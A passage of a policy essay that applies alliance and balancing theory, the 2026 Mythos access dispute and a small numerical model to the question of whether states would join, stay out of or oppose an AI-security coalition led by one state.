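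Governments also disagreed about which state was the greatest threat. Poland feared the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and in 1939 it refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory to fight the Germans. Britain had to keep ships and money for a possible war with Japan. *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Frendem (2016), develops a theory of this problem and argues that a great power facing a potential hegemon also has to think about its neighbours. Resisting the hegemon uses up resources that the state may need against a neighbour, and the neighbour may respond by allying with the hegemon.

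Frendem therefore expects a state to balance when its neighbours are not very dangerous and its support would probably help the hegemon to dominate everyone. He expects the state to join the hegemon when its neighbours are dangerous and its support is unlikely to have that effect, and to mix the two strategies when both risks are high. He reports that tests on European great powers between 1683 and 1913 support the theory well. Poland was not a great power and falls outside his period, but it faced much the same dilemma. Some states could make a similar calculation when deciding how to respond to an AI coalition. A government that distrusts the lead state may join anyway if a hostile neighbour is about to become a member.

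The last obstacle is the time and money it takes to catch up. Britain's military chiefs advised against going to war over Czechoslovakia in 1938, partly because the country's air defences were unfinished. Britain built more fighters and radar stations while it waited, but Germany took over the Czech arms industry. The problem is worse when the leader is far ahead and still improving, since the follower has to spend heavily for years before it is any safer. A government might spend a large part of its budget on an AI model that is out of date by the time it is finished. It could reasonably decide to buy protection from the leader, even if it would much rather have its own.

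A large coalition did eventually form against Germany. Schroeder notes that some states that had sided with Hitler changed alignment as the war turned, and Romania did so in August 1944. Whether the case counts as balancing depends on when a study ends. One that ended in 1938 would record a failure and miss what had formed by 1942, one of the largest balancing coalitions in history. The delay mattered more than the final result to the countries Germany occupied in between.

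### The dispute over soft balancing

After the Soviet Union collapsed, no great-power coalition formed against the United States, although its power had no historical precedent. Some scholars thought that states had begun to resist it in a milder form. In 2005 the political scientist Robert Pape described this as soft balancing, in which states use diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to delay and frustrate a dominant power without challenging it militarily. The main example was opposition to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations resolution authorising the war, and the sponsors dropped the resolution. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkey.

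Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied the same year that ordinary motives explained these events better. Many governments thought the war was a bad idea, and most of their voters agreed. Russia's arms sales to China, which others had cited as balancing, also earned money for a struggling industry. If every disagreement with Washington counts as soft balancing, the term no longer identifies a response to American power.

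The dispute is about whether these governments were resisting American power in general or this particular war. Their later behaviour mostly supports Brooks and Wohlforth. France and Germany did not build a rival alliance, and in 2009 France returned to NATO's integrated military command, which it had left in 1966. Still, Pape was right that states can obstruct a much stronger power, whatever their motives. Turkey's vote, for example, forced the United States to change its invasion plan.

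France, Germany and Turkey were all American allies at the time, so the case is directly relevant to an open coalition. A state can accept a dominant power's protection and still obstruct its policies. In an AI coalition, a member might use its place on the board to block an operation, delay access for inspectors, or refuse to let the lead state use a local data centre against a suspected rogue agent. The lead state would probably find this infuriating, but it could reassure an outside government, because it would show that members had some control.

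Analysts also disagree about why no military alliance formed against the United States. According to Christopher Layne, supporters of American primacy argue that the United States is too strong for other states to realistically balance against it, and that its dominance is benevolent, so they have no reason to. Advocates of restraint doubt that this can last. According to a summary by the think tank Defense Priorities, they expect the pursuit of global dominance to overstretch the United States and provoke other powers to balance against it.

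An AI coalition would need to know which of the two arguments is right. If other states hold back because resistance looks hopeless, they could start balancing when a rival catches up, however well the coalition has behaved. If they hold back because they see the leader as benign, it could lose many friends by abusing its systems even once, while it was still far ahead. Both reasons may have applied to the United States, so it is hard to tell from that case how much either would matter alone.

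### Is a lead in AI more like an army or a navy?

Levy and Thompson's results suggest that if AI resembles an army, other great powers should combine against a lead state that comes close to dominance. If AI resembles a navy, they should be more likely to ally with the lead state than against it.

One reason to compare the coalition to a naval power is that the cyber defence and pathogen detection it sells do not require soldiers on anyone's territory. The lead state would also have commercial reasons to supply them widely, much as sea powers wanted open markets, and the cost of building an alternative would discourage most competitors. A government might dislike depending on foreign AI, roughly as nineteenth-century governments disliked depending on British shipping and finance, but it would complain about the price and keep using it.

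Finance also shows the limits of this argument, because a leading economy can use its position to coerce other states. After Western sanctions in 2014, Russia began building its own interbank messaging system so that it would be less exposed if it lost access to the international one. This was a form of internal balancing, although Russia faced no invasion. States may tolerate economic dominance until it is used against them or a country like them.

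The argument for comparing AI to an army rather than a navy is that AI could threaten a country from within. An AI system with access to a country's ministries, power grid and telephone networks could not occupy land, but it might be able to blackmail leaders, disrupt an election or shut down the capital. A navy could blockade a port but had no comparable way to interfere in a government's internal affairs. A very large lead in AI might also produce weapons that make other countries' armies useless, which would put their territory at risk too.

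Even if a lead in AI is more like a navy, it would not necessarily be peaceful. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) find that navies bring diplomatic recognition as well as reach, but argue that their mobility and stealth make a state's priorities unclear and contribute to errors in judging the local balance of power. These errors could be worse with AI, which is even harder for outsiders to observe.

Both comparisons may be right, but for different states. A distant uncommitted state with no AI industry is unlikely to match the lead state and has much to gain from its services, so it will probably treat the coalition as it would a sea power. The rival power has more to lose, because it has secrets and weapons that the lead state would like to reach. The rival can also afford to build its own systems. It will probably treat the coalition more like an army on its border, especially if the lead is growing.

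The coalition could try to remain more like a naval power than a land power by limiting its access to other countries' systems and letting them cut the connection. But a lead state might need only an afternoon to turn a system that repairs software into one that attacks it, and nobody outside would see the change. Britain would have needed years of recruitment and training to turn its fleet into a large army, which its neighbours would have noticed.

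## What a state gains and gives up by joining

The coalition would make the country of twenty million people in the earlier example safer from rogue agents even if the country never joined. But it would repair the country's hospital software only if the country joined and opened its networks. The government would therefore care most about the services that only members get and how much control over its own affairs it must give up for them.

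### Services the coalition can withhold

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats the defence an alliance produces as a public good. It calls a good public if the supplier cannot feasibly exclude people who do not pay, or if one more user costs the others little or nothing. NATO's protection mostly had both properties. Once the alliance was defending France and Germany, for example, it could defend Belgium at almost no extra cost.

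The supplier of a club good can exclude outsiders. The economist James Buchanan worked out the theory in 1965, and a swimming pool is the usual example. A locked gate keeps non-members out, and members barely get in one another's way until the pool gets crowded.

Repairing a country's own networks is a club good, because the coalition has to connect to a network before it can repair it. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen, and the coalition could reserve its best screening system for companies in member states. These services can also become crowded. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement about a programme that lets selected organisations search their software with a powerful AI model, the slow part of the work is now checking, reporting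 and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Existing members may not welcome a newcomer that needs the same engineers for this work.

Some of the protection meant for members will also reach non-members. Many of the organisations in Anthropic's programme maintain software that governments and companies around the world rely on, so a non-member's hospitals may get the repaired version with their next ordinary update. The coalition can still deny a non-member early warnings, assistance with installing repairs, and work on software that only that country uses.

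The coalition may not always want to withhold its defences from outsiders. Unrepaired computers abroad give a rogue agent somewhere to hide, and a pathogen made by an unscreened DNA company would spread beyond the country that ordered it. Withholding DNA screening would therefore be easy but foolish. Repairing a tax office or a power grid is a better recruiting tool, because a state that goes without it bears most of the harm itself.

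### Who pays for protection that reaches everyone

Suppose a new centre for detecting rogue agents would cost 10 units, and would be worth 8 to the lead state and 1 to each of its four partners. The benefits add up to 12, so the group should build it, but no state would build it alone. In Olson and Zeckhauser's general rule, each member acting separately buys defence until one more unit is worth to it only what that unit costs. The group would do better to keep buying until the combined value of one more unit to all members equals its cost. An alliance therefore produces too little defence, and the member that values it most usually pays more than its share. In their simplest example, Big Atlantis buys all the defence it wants. Little Atlantis would have bought some if it were alone, but Big Atlantis's defence already gives it enough, so it buys none.

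NATO in 1964 roughly fitted this pattern. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, statistically significant but leaving a lot unexplained. Portugal had one of the smallest economies but spent 7.7% while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The war was unrelated to NATO, but the troops still added to the alliance's strength.

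The pattern changed when members agreed in advance to split a cost. NATO countries paid for shared depots and pipelines by fixed percentages. Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960 imply that the United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and 74% of their military spending, but it paid only 37% of the cost of these facilities. Another reason for the low US share was that the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries. An AI coalition could copy both features. If each partner paid a twelfth of the cost of the detection centre, it would pay about 0.83 units for a benefit of 1, and the lead state would pay 6.67 for a benefit of 8.

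Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a country sheltered behind an alliance member may prefer to stay out, because the alliance can hardly avoid protecting it. Nearly every country is in that position with rogue AI agents. The lead state could threaten to ignore a rogue agent in a non-member's data centre, but few governments would believe the threat, since the agent might attack the lead state next. A coalition that offered only this protection would probably have few members, even if many states supported it. To recruit, it also has to offer services that it can withhold from non-members.

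The coalition can also withdraw those services later. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies bargain from a strong position once they have signed a treaty, because the large powers can no longer threaten to leave them undefended. A remote AI service lets the lead state make that threat again, because it could suspend a difficult member's network repairs while still honouring the treaty and hunting rogue agents.

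### Trading autonomy for security

In 1991, the political scientist James Morrow described how weaker states give up autonomy in exchange for protection. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* quotes his definition of an asymmetric alliance as one in which "one ally gains security and the other autonomy". Autonomy here means a state's freedom to pursue the changes it wants in the world. The stronger ally gains some autonomy when it gets military bases abroad or a say in the weaker ally's policies.

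In the example, the new member gives up autonomy by accepting the coalition's inspectors, safety rules and engineers. The lead state gains some influence over the new member's AI policy and can see into its networks.

Morrow studied 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, and he gave reasons to expect unequal alliances to outlast equal ones. When one of two equal allies becomes stronger or weaker, they have to renegotiate what each gets. A weak ally that contributes a harbour can still provide it if its army shrinks. Access to a member's networks is similar, since its value to the lead state does not depend much on the quality of the member's own AI. But Morrow also predicted that an ally whose capabilities grow will demand more autonomy from its partner. If the lead state's AI keeps improving faster than everyone else's, the lead state could demand more from members after they have joined.

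Japan's experience suggests that the concessions a state makes to an ally are slow to shrink. According to Miyaoka, Japan took on more of the military work in its alliance with the United States from the late 1970s onwards. Yet the area of American bases in Japan changed little between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan kept paying towards their cost. One of his tentative explanations is that Washington worries it could not easily get a base back after giving it up. A lead state might likewise worry about giving up access to a ministry's network. Japan is only one case, and Miyaoka notes an argument that South Korea's growing power might encourage it to reclaim some autonomy. Still, a government that plans to join now and renegotiate when it is stronger should probably not count on getting better terms.

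### Abandonment and entrapment

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) identifies two fears that pull allies in opposite directions: abandonment, in which an ally fails to keep its promise, and entrapment, in which an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests that the state does not fully share. Firm support for an ally makes abandonment less likely, but it can also make the ally more aggressive. Before 1914, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, realised that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. He could do little about it because he feared that both partners would abandon Britain if he tried.

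A lead state could abandon a member of an AI coalition quietly. If it sent the member's updates a month late, the member might not know whether it was being punished or the lead state had a backlog. Snyder observes that the stronger ally usually depends less on its partner for its own defence, but has a strategic interest in keeping the partner out of an enemy's hands. The United States had such an interest in western Europe during the Cold War. A lead state would likewise want to keep rogue agents out of a member's data centres, but it would have much less interest in protecting the member's hospital records. In a quarrel, the member is therefore most likely to lose the services that persuaded it to join.

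Entrapment could begin with an operation against a rogue agent. Suppose the lead state believes that one is running on computers in the rival power's territory, and uses a member's data centre to break into them. The rival might retaliate against the member because it is easier to hurt than the lead state. The member's government might not know that a remote update had made such an attack possible.

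Junior allies sometimes help with distant conflicts. In the 2000s, Japan sent forces to the Indian Ocean and Iraq to provide logistics and reconstruction help during the American-led war on terror. The Japanese government chose to do this, so entrapment is too strong a word, but a state that relies on another for protection may find it hard to refuse requests for such help.

The lead state has to consider the opposite danger, that a well-protected member will provoke the rival and expect to be rescued. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have not identified any war the United States fought to defend an ally whose aggression an American commitment had encouraged. It does find that the United States' concern for its reputation or its allies' interests contributed to its involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. This evidence is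 about the risks to the strongest member, so it offers little reassurance to a small one.

### What the centre of a network can do

A service run from one country's data centres also creates dangers that an ordinary alliance does not. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied similar dangers in international banking and the internet. They argue that large networks tend to develop hubs that carry much of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about the network's users, which they call the panopticon effect after a prison design that lets a guard watch every cell. It can also cut users off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

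A state that controls a hub can use it against others only if it has laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could spy on users of the financial messaging system and cut them off, if they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could spy without its allies' consent, but it lacked institutions that could order companies to cut another country off.

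The coalition's service would be designed as a hub. Its systems would need a list of the security flaws in a ministry's network to repair them, and that list would be just as useful to a spy. The pathogen detection systems would also collect a good deal of information about the population's health. The lead state could cut a member off just by closing its account.

A government considering joining would therefore want to know whether the lead state's law allows this. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict foreign access to AI models at very short notice.

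### The Mythos case

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Instead it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that twelve American technology companies formed the inner circle, and that about forty other organisations received access. Britain was already running its own tests, while European authorities could see almost nothing of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, also had access. The listed price for participants was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being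 a short piece of text.

The European Commission asked for access for weeks without success, its spokesperson said in a press report, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. A critic quoted in the same report complained that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power". TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, a weaker source, claims that the White House controlled access outside the United States and that the Commission had to seek American permission. OpenAI was offering a cyber version of its GPT-5.5 model to the Commission and to European governments and businesses, so Europe had another supplier, though also an American one.

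On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. They included operators of power, water and health systems, and all the new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The company had worked with the American government, among others, before the expansion. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so the benefits were probably large.

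Ten days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the problem minor and objected to the order, but complied the same day by switching both models off for everyone. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it cut off everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time, and the models stayed off until the government lifted the controls.

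Some American firms kept the older Mythos Preview after the order, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, went without it. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* describes the order as a ban on distributing certain models to foreign users without a licence, and says it did not affect everyone in Project Glasswing. Cisco and Dragos, the two firms that confirmed they still had the model, are both American. ENISA had received an invitation to join the programme, but The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that it then learned it would not get access. *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, says ENISA already had access and lost it.

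French politicians from the far right to the far left took the ban as proof that Europe could not depend on foreign companies for strategic capabilities, according to SoftwareSeni. Yet the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, later that month. The ban may have made European governments trust Washington less, but they still had reasons to work with it.

There is less evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the model's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers, and it is unclear which foreign governments, if any, can use them.

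The Mythos case is an imperfect guide to an AI coalition, because Anthropic was selling a product and had no treaty with its foreign users. A treaty could require the lead state to give notice and reasons. Even so, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. The American government can evidently cut foreigners off from AI models, a kind of power that Farrell and Newman found it lacked over the internet. Using that power also harmed American customers, who lost the models too.

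### Joint ownership

Members might feel safer if they owned the service together and could vote on whether to suspend anyone, but this may not protect them from outside pressure. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments, is based in Belgium and owned by its member institutions. In 2018, the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions, including penalties on foreign firms. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", as Farrell and Newman recount. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway, because its owners depended heavily on business in dollars and the United States could penalise them wherever SWIFT was based.

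A jointly owned AI service would have the same weakness if its models, engineers or chips were subject to the lead state's law. The number of votes each member had would matter less than whether the lead state's officials could overrule the board. Joint ownership would be worth little unless the lead state gave up its right to act alone, even in what it regarded as an emergency. It would find that hard to accept if it thought a model was helping someone plan attacks.

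### Local hosting

If the models ran in the member's own data centres, its data could stay in the country and the lead state could not cut it off just by closing an account. In SWIFT's case, local storage allowed Europe to set conditions on American access to its data, though it did not end that access. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government obtained payment records from SWIFT's data centre in the United States. SWIFT later stopped storing messages between European banks there, and in 2010 the American government had to negotiate an agreement with the European Union to keep getting the data.

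Local hosting would make it harder for the lead state to notice misuse. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for thirty days, so that it could investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Without such access, the lead state might not notice if a member, or someone who had broken into its data centre, used the repair system to find targets. The lead state would also have to worry about theft of the model.

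The member would still depend on foreign chips and updates. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings points out that this leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. But hosting the models locally might make the lead state less likely to abandon the member. According to Miyaoka, the Japanese government regards the American forces on its soil as a "tripwire" that would bring the United States into a war. A lead state with its best models in a member's data centre would have a similar reason to defend that member, although the rival power would have more reason to attack it.

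### Irrevocable access

The lead state could make a stronger promise by offering access that it cannot take back. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could make this possible. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks and encrypts everything going in and out. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the secret keys inside would be erased. The lead state could then send an encrypted model that only approved chips can run. The member could use the model in private, but could not copy it, alter it or remove its safeguards.

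Whether such access is irrevocable depends on who controls the updates. The second processor could require new firmware every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Petrie and colleagues say that the power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. If the lead state alone held that power, it could change the rules to cut a member off. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the hardware is feasible, but several technical problems remain unsolved and early versions may be less secure.

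If members had a permanent right to use a model, the lead state would lose its main way of punishing a member that broke the safety rules, and it could not recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. The member might also gain less than it hoped, because defences become less effective as attackers improve. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Without updates, a permanent right to use an older model could soon be worth very little.

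A compromise would make access to each installed model irrevocable but let the lead state stop future updates. A member that lost its updates would become less safe over several months instead of overnight, and could use the time to look for another supplier. The lead state would keep some leverage over members that broke the rules, but it could no longer shut down their defences during a crisis.

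Members can also prepare a fallback without asking the lead state. Brookings suggests that countries keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in case they lose access to better ones. Open-weight models may be good enough for some of the work. The Next Web reports that Stanislav Fort, the founder of a security company, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. This is modest evidence, since recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than finding an unknown one. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, which would be the lead state's most likely rival if the United States led the coalition. A member that kept one ready would be hedging, and the lead state might object to having it on networks that the coalition protects.

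## A worked example of the choice to join, stay out or oppose

The gains and costs of membership pull in different directions, and a small numerical model can show when each of them decides the matter. Suppose the country of twenty million people has three options. It can join the coalition, stay out, or oppose it by building its own defences and working with other opponents. Its government wants to keep its expected loss over the next ten years as low as possible, and it calculates the loss like this:

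Expected loss = (chance of a rogue-AI disaster × 100) + (chance of coercion by the coalition × 50) + fixed cost

The example treats a disaster caused by rogue agents as twice as bad as coercion, in which the coalition uses its systems to make the country give way on something important. Joining brings a fixed loss of 3, from fees, inspections and reduced autonomy. Opposing brings a fixed loss of 4, from duplicate systems and lost trade, and staying out brings none. All the numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the true ones, and the model is useful only for seeing which changes to the numbers would change the decision.

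### Four cases

A government that trusts the coalition might put the risk of a disaster at 0.02 for members and 0.10 for everyone else, and the risk of coercion at 0.03 if it joins, 0.05 if it stays out and 0.02 if it opposes the coalition. Its expected loss is then 2 + 1.5 + 3 = 6.5 if it joins, 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 if it stays out and 10 + 1 + 4 = 15 if it opposes. The government joins, mainly because membership reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 8 units.

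The other three cases each change one or two of these risks.

| Case | Disaster risk (members / others) | Coercion risk (join / stay out / oppose) | Expected loss (join / stay out / oppose) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trusted coalition | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.03 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 6.5 / 12.5 / 15 | Join |
| 2. Protection spills over | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 6.5 / 5.5 / 8 | Stay out |
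| 3. Feared coalition that can be resisted | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.05 | 20 / 25 / 16.5 | Oppose |
| 4. Feared coalition that cannot be resisted | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.35 | 20 / 25 / 31.5 | Join |

The state joins in both case 1 and case 4, but for different reasons. In case 4 it is bandwagoning, like Country B in the earlier example. Coercion accounts for 15 of the 20 units it still expects to lose as a member, compared with 1.5 of 6.5 in case 1.

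### When the protection reaches outsiders

In case 2 the coalition hunts rogue agents so well that outsiders are nearly as safe as members. Joining would reduce the country's expected loss from a disaster by 1 unit and from coercion by 1, but the fixed cost of joining is 3, so the country stays out and free-rides. It would join if the fixed cost fell below 2, or if the coalition reserved enough of its protection for members that outsiders' disaster risk rose above 0.04.

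The outside risk is only 0.03 because other states have built the coalition. If they all reasoned the same way, nobody would build it and the risk would go back to 0.10. Economists have studied this problem mostly in climate agreements, with discouraging results. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) models countries that differ in how vulnerable they are to environmental damage. When countries can leave freely, the process of forming a coalition can settle on one with two vulnerable countries, but never on a larger one. An AI coalition could try to hold together by making it harder to leave, but that would put off any state already worried about coercion.

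In case 2, the state joins if a disaster would cause a loss of 300 instead of 100, because joining then gives a loss of 10.5 and staying out gives 11.5. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) finds that a more frightening threat has the opposite effect for the climate, where the danger of abrupt "tipping" strengthens free-riding and makes coalitions smaller. One reason for the difference is that a cut in emissions benefits the whole world while the country that makes it bears the cost. Members in case 2 are still slightly safer than outsiders, and that advantage is worth more when the disaster is larger. If they were no safer, the size of the disaster would not affect the choice.

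### How much fear it takes to oppose

In both Case 3 and Case 4, the government puts the chance of coercion at 0.30 whether it joins or stays out. The cases differ only in what opposing the coalition would achieve.

Opposing gives up 8 units of protection from a disaster and costs 1 unit more than joining. Each percentage point of coercion risk is worth half a unit, so opposing is better than joining only if it cuts that risk by more than 18 percentage points. A government that put the chance of coercion at 90% would still join if opposing would only lower it to 80%, while one that put it at 20% would oppose if that would lower it to 1%. To predict a state's choice, we therefore need to know how much it thinks opposing would reduce the risk, as well as how much it fears the coalition.

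Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, reach a related conclusion with a much more elaborate model. They find that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities is a bigger obstacle to balancing than uncertainty about its intentions. A state that knows how strong a possible enemy is can work out how large a response it would need if that enemy proved hostile, but if it knows only that the enemy is hostile, it can't tell how much to spend or how many allies to find. This makes reactions to an AI coalition hard to forecast, because outsiders can't easily see the coalition's capabilities.

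Savic and Shirkey also argue that all balancing comes from commitment problems, in which a state cannot credibly promise what it will do once it is stronger. If it could, the two sides would strike a bargain and save the resources that balancing uses. In the example, if the lead state could bind itself, the coercion risk for members would fall from 0.30 to about 0.03, which would turn the feared coalition into the trusted one without changing its power.

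### When the choice depends on company

So far the country has chosen as if no other state were doing the same. In practice, resistance probably works better in a group, because opponents can share defences and the coalition has to spread its pressure more thinly. Let *k* be the number of other states that oppose the coalition, up to a maximum of 6, and let each of them lower the opposing state's coercion risk by 0.05:

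Loss from opposing = 10 + 50 × (0.35 − 0.05*k*) + 4 = 31.5 − 2.5*k*

A state that opposes alone loses 31.5, as in case 4. If four others also oppose, it loses 21.5, which is still more than the 20 it would lose by joining. With five others it loses 19, so opposing becomes the better choice. With six it loses 16.5, as in case 3. Whether states can resist a given coalition may therefore depend on how many of them oppose it.

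Suppose seven states all face these numbers. If all seven join, none wants to switch, because it would be opposing alone. If all seven oppose, none wants to join, because its loss would rise from 16.5 to 20. Both outcomes are stable, even though all seven states would be better off opposing. A split is unlikely to last. If five oppose and two join, each opponent has only four companions and would rather join, while each member would have five companions in opposing and would rather do that. The next state to switch could lead the rest to all join or all oppose.

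Each government therefore has to guess what the others will do. If it thinks each of the other six is equally likely to oppose, opposing is worthwhile only when that likelihood is above about 77%. Seven governments that all dislike the coalition, and would all be safer resisting it together, could easily end up joining because none was that confident the others would oppose it.

When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, according to Savic and Shirkey, Belgium, Poland and Czechoslovakia all declared their loyalty to France and then waited for France to move. France doubted that Britain would help, and it ordered only a limited mobilisation. In 1938 a member of the Polish foreign minister's staff told a senior British official that Poland would fight beside Britain and France if they resisted Germany, but would otherwise annex the area around Těšín in Czechoslovakia. Britain and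 France gave way, and Poland annexed the area. Savic and Shirkey describe this as a move from balancing to limited bandwagoning as the odds of allied help fell. Poland also wanted Těšín for its own sake, so those odds explain only part of what it did.

### Why the first states to move matter

The lead state can get all seven to join by winning over two of them, provided those two cannot withdraw. Each of the other five can then have at most four fellow opponents, so all five join as well.

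The lead state could recruit those two with small side payments, even if everyone expected the opposition to succeed. Joining would raise the first state's loss from 16.5 to 20, so a payment slightly above 3.5 would be enough. Once it had joined, the remaining six could expect to lose 19 each by opposing together, so the second would want only slightly more than 1. The lead state would get seven members for about 4.5 units, and the five it didn't pay would be worse off than if the opposition had held. The separate deals that Qin made with its enemies in ancient China may have worked partly in this way.

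Schweller describes a view of world politics, common among people who think bandwagoning is the rule, in which small local disturbances spread through a highly connected system. The example partly supports this view, but only near the tipping point. If opposing were the better choice even for a state acting alone, as it is in case 3, two early members would not lead any other state to join.

Opponents can also commit early. They could sign a pact that takes effect only when six states have ratified it, so that no government risks opposing the coalition with too few allies. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which models cooperation among AI researchers, notes that many international agreements have such a ratification threshold. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models a similar rule, in which a larger coalition forms only if all its prospective members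 agree, and they make the up-front sacrifice only if it forms. The model also allows players to hold mistaken beliefs, which could undo the benefit of a pact if governments misjudged how many opponents were enough. Signing might still be risky, because the coalition could punish the first signatories while they waited for the sixth.

### The temptation to let others oppose

The opposing outcome depends on the assumption that opponents protect one another but not states that stay out. This may well be wrong, because opposition might restrain the coalition's behaviour towards everyone. If each opponent also lowered the coercion risk for outsiders by 0.05, staying out would give a loss of 25 − 2.5*k*, which is always 6.5 less than the loss from opposing. Each opponent would prefer to stay out and let the others restrain the coalition, so the opposition would collapse. With no opponents left,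 all seven states would join the coalition.

Savic and Shirkey's model includes the same temptation, and it also gives the smallest number of states that can offset a threat:

*n* = *N* × α × (β + γ) / *x*

*N* is the number of states that might balance. The challenger has an aggressiveness α, from 0 to 1, and a share of power β, which its latest move increases by γ. The strength of the response if every state takes part is *x*.

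Suppose there are seven possible balancers and a fully aggressive challenger that has 40% of all power and is about to gain another 10 percentage points. If the seven can muster the remaining 60%, the formula gives 7 × 0.5 / 0.6, or about 5.8, so six of them have to act. If the challenger actually has 35%, five are enough and two can stay out, but if it has 45%, all seven are needed and a single defection ruins the opposition. Uncertainty about intentions does less harm here, because six states that know the challenger's strength can form a coalition and wait to see what the challenger does.

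States that want to oppose the coalition may wait before forming a rival one. Savic and Shirkey find that states are more tempted to delay balancing than to leave it to others. Waiting makes sense for a state that is rearming faster than its opponent, as Britain and France hoped they were in the 1930s, but not against a lead state whose AI is improving faster than anyone else's.

### Powell's model of alignment

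Most formal work on how states align is about war, and the best-known treatment is Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). Powell starts from anarchy, as Waltz does. A threatened state can move more of its own resources into defence, try to settle the dispute, or draw on the strength of allies.

Powell's alignment model has three states. One considers attacking, and if it attacks only one of the others, the third must help the victim, join the attacker or wait. The survivors then bargain over the result. Joining the stronger side makes victory more likely but leaves the state facing a more powerful partner when they divide the gains. Waiting avoids the fighting, but the state may then have to deal with the winner alone. He found no general tendency to balance. The choice depends on factors such as the cost of fighting and how much stronger two armies are together than apart.

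The worked example is weakly consistent with this, since small changes in its numbers lead to joining, waiting or opposing. Niou and Zeigler also find no uniform preference in their model, where it is generally better to bandwagon with friends and balance against enemies. But the example treats coercion as a fixed probability, whereas Powell's third state must consider what its partner will do after they have won. The same worry can keep a three-man junta stable. Any two members could remove the third, but the weaker of the two has reason to fear that he would be next, so he leaves the third in place. A member of an AI coalition might likewise be reluctant to help the lead state cripple the rival power, because the rival's strength is one of the reasons the lead state treats its partners well.

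Savic and Shirkey rank buck-passing below delay as a cause of failed balancing, but they place Powell among the writers who see it as central. Delay and buck-passing are hard to tell apart in practice. A government that puts off its own AI defence programme for two years may be waiting for better technology or hoping that its neighbour will go first, and the government itself may not have decided between these reasons.

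### What the example leaves out

The rival power does nothing in the example, but it might punish states for joining. In case 1, joining beats staying out by 6 units, so a 20% chance of punishment would keep the country out if the punishment took away more than 30 units. That threshold is lower than the country's loss from being coerced by the coalition. The rival might also accept compensation. *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) argues that new alliances rarely provoke preventive wars because the prospective allies can offer their common enemy concessions that offset its expected loss of power.

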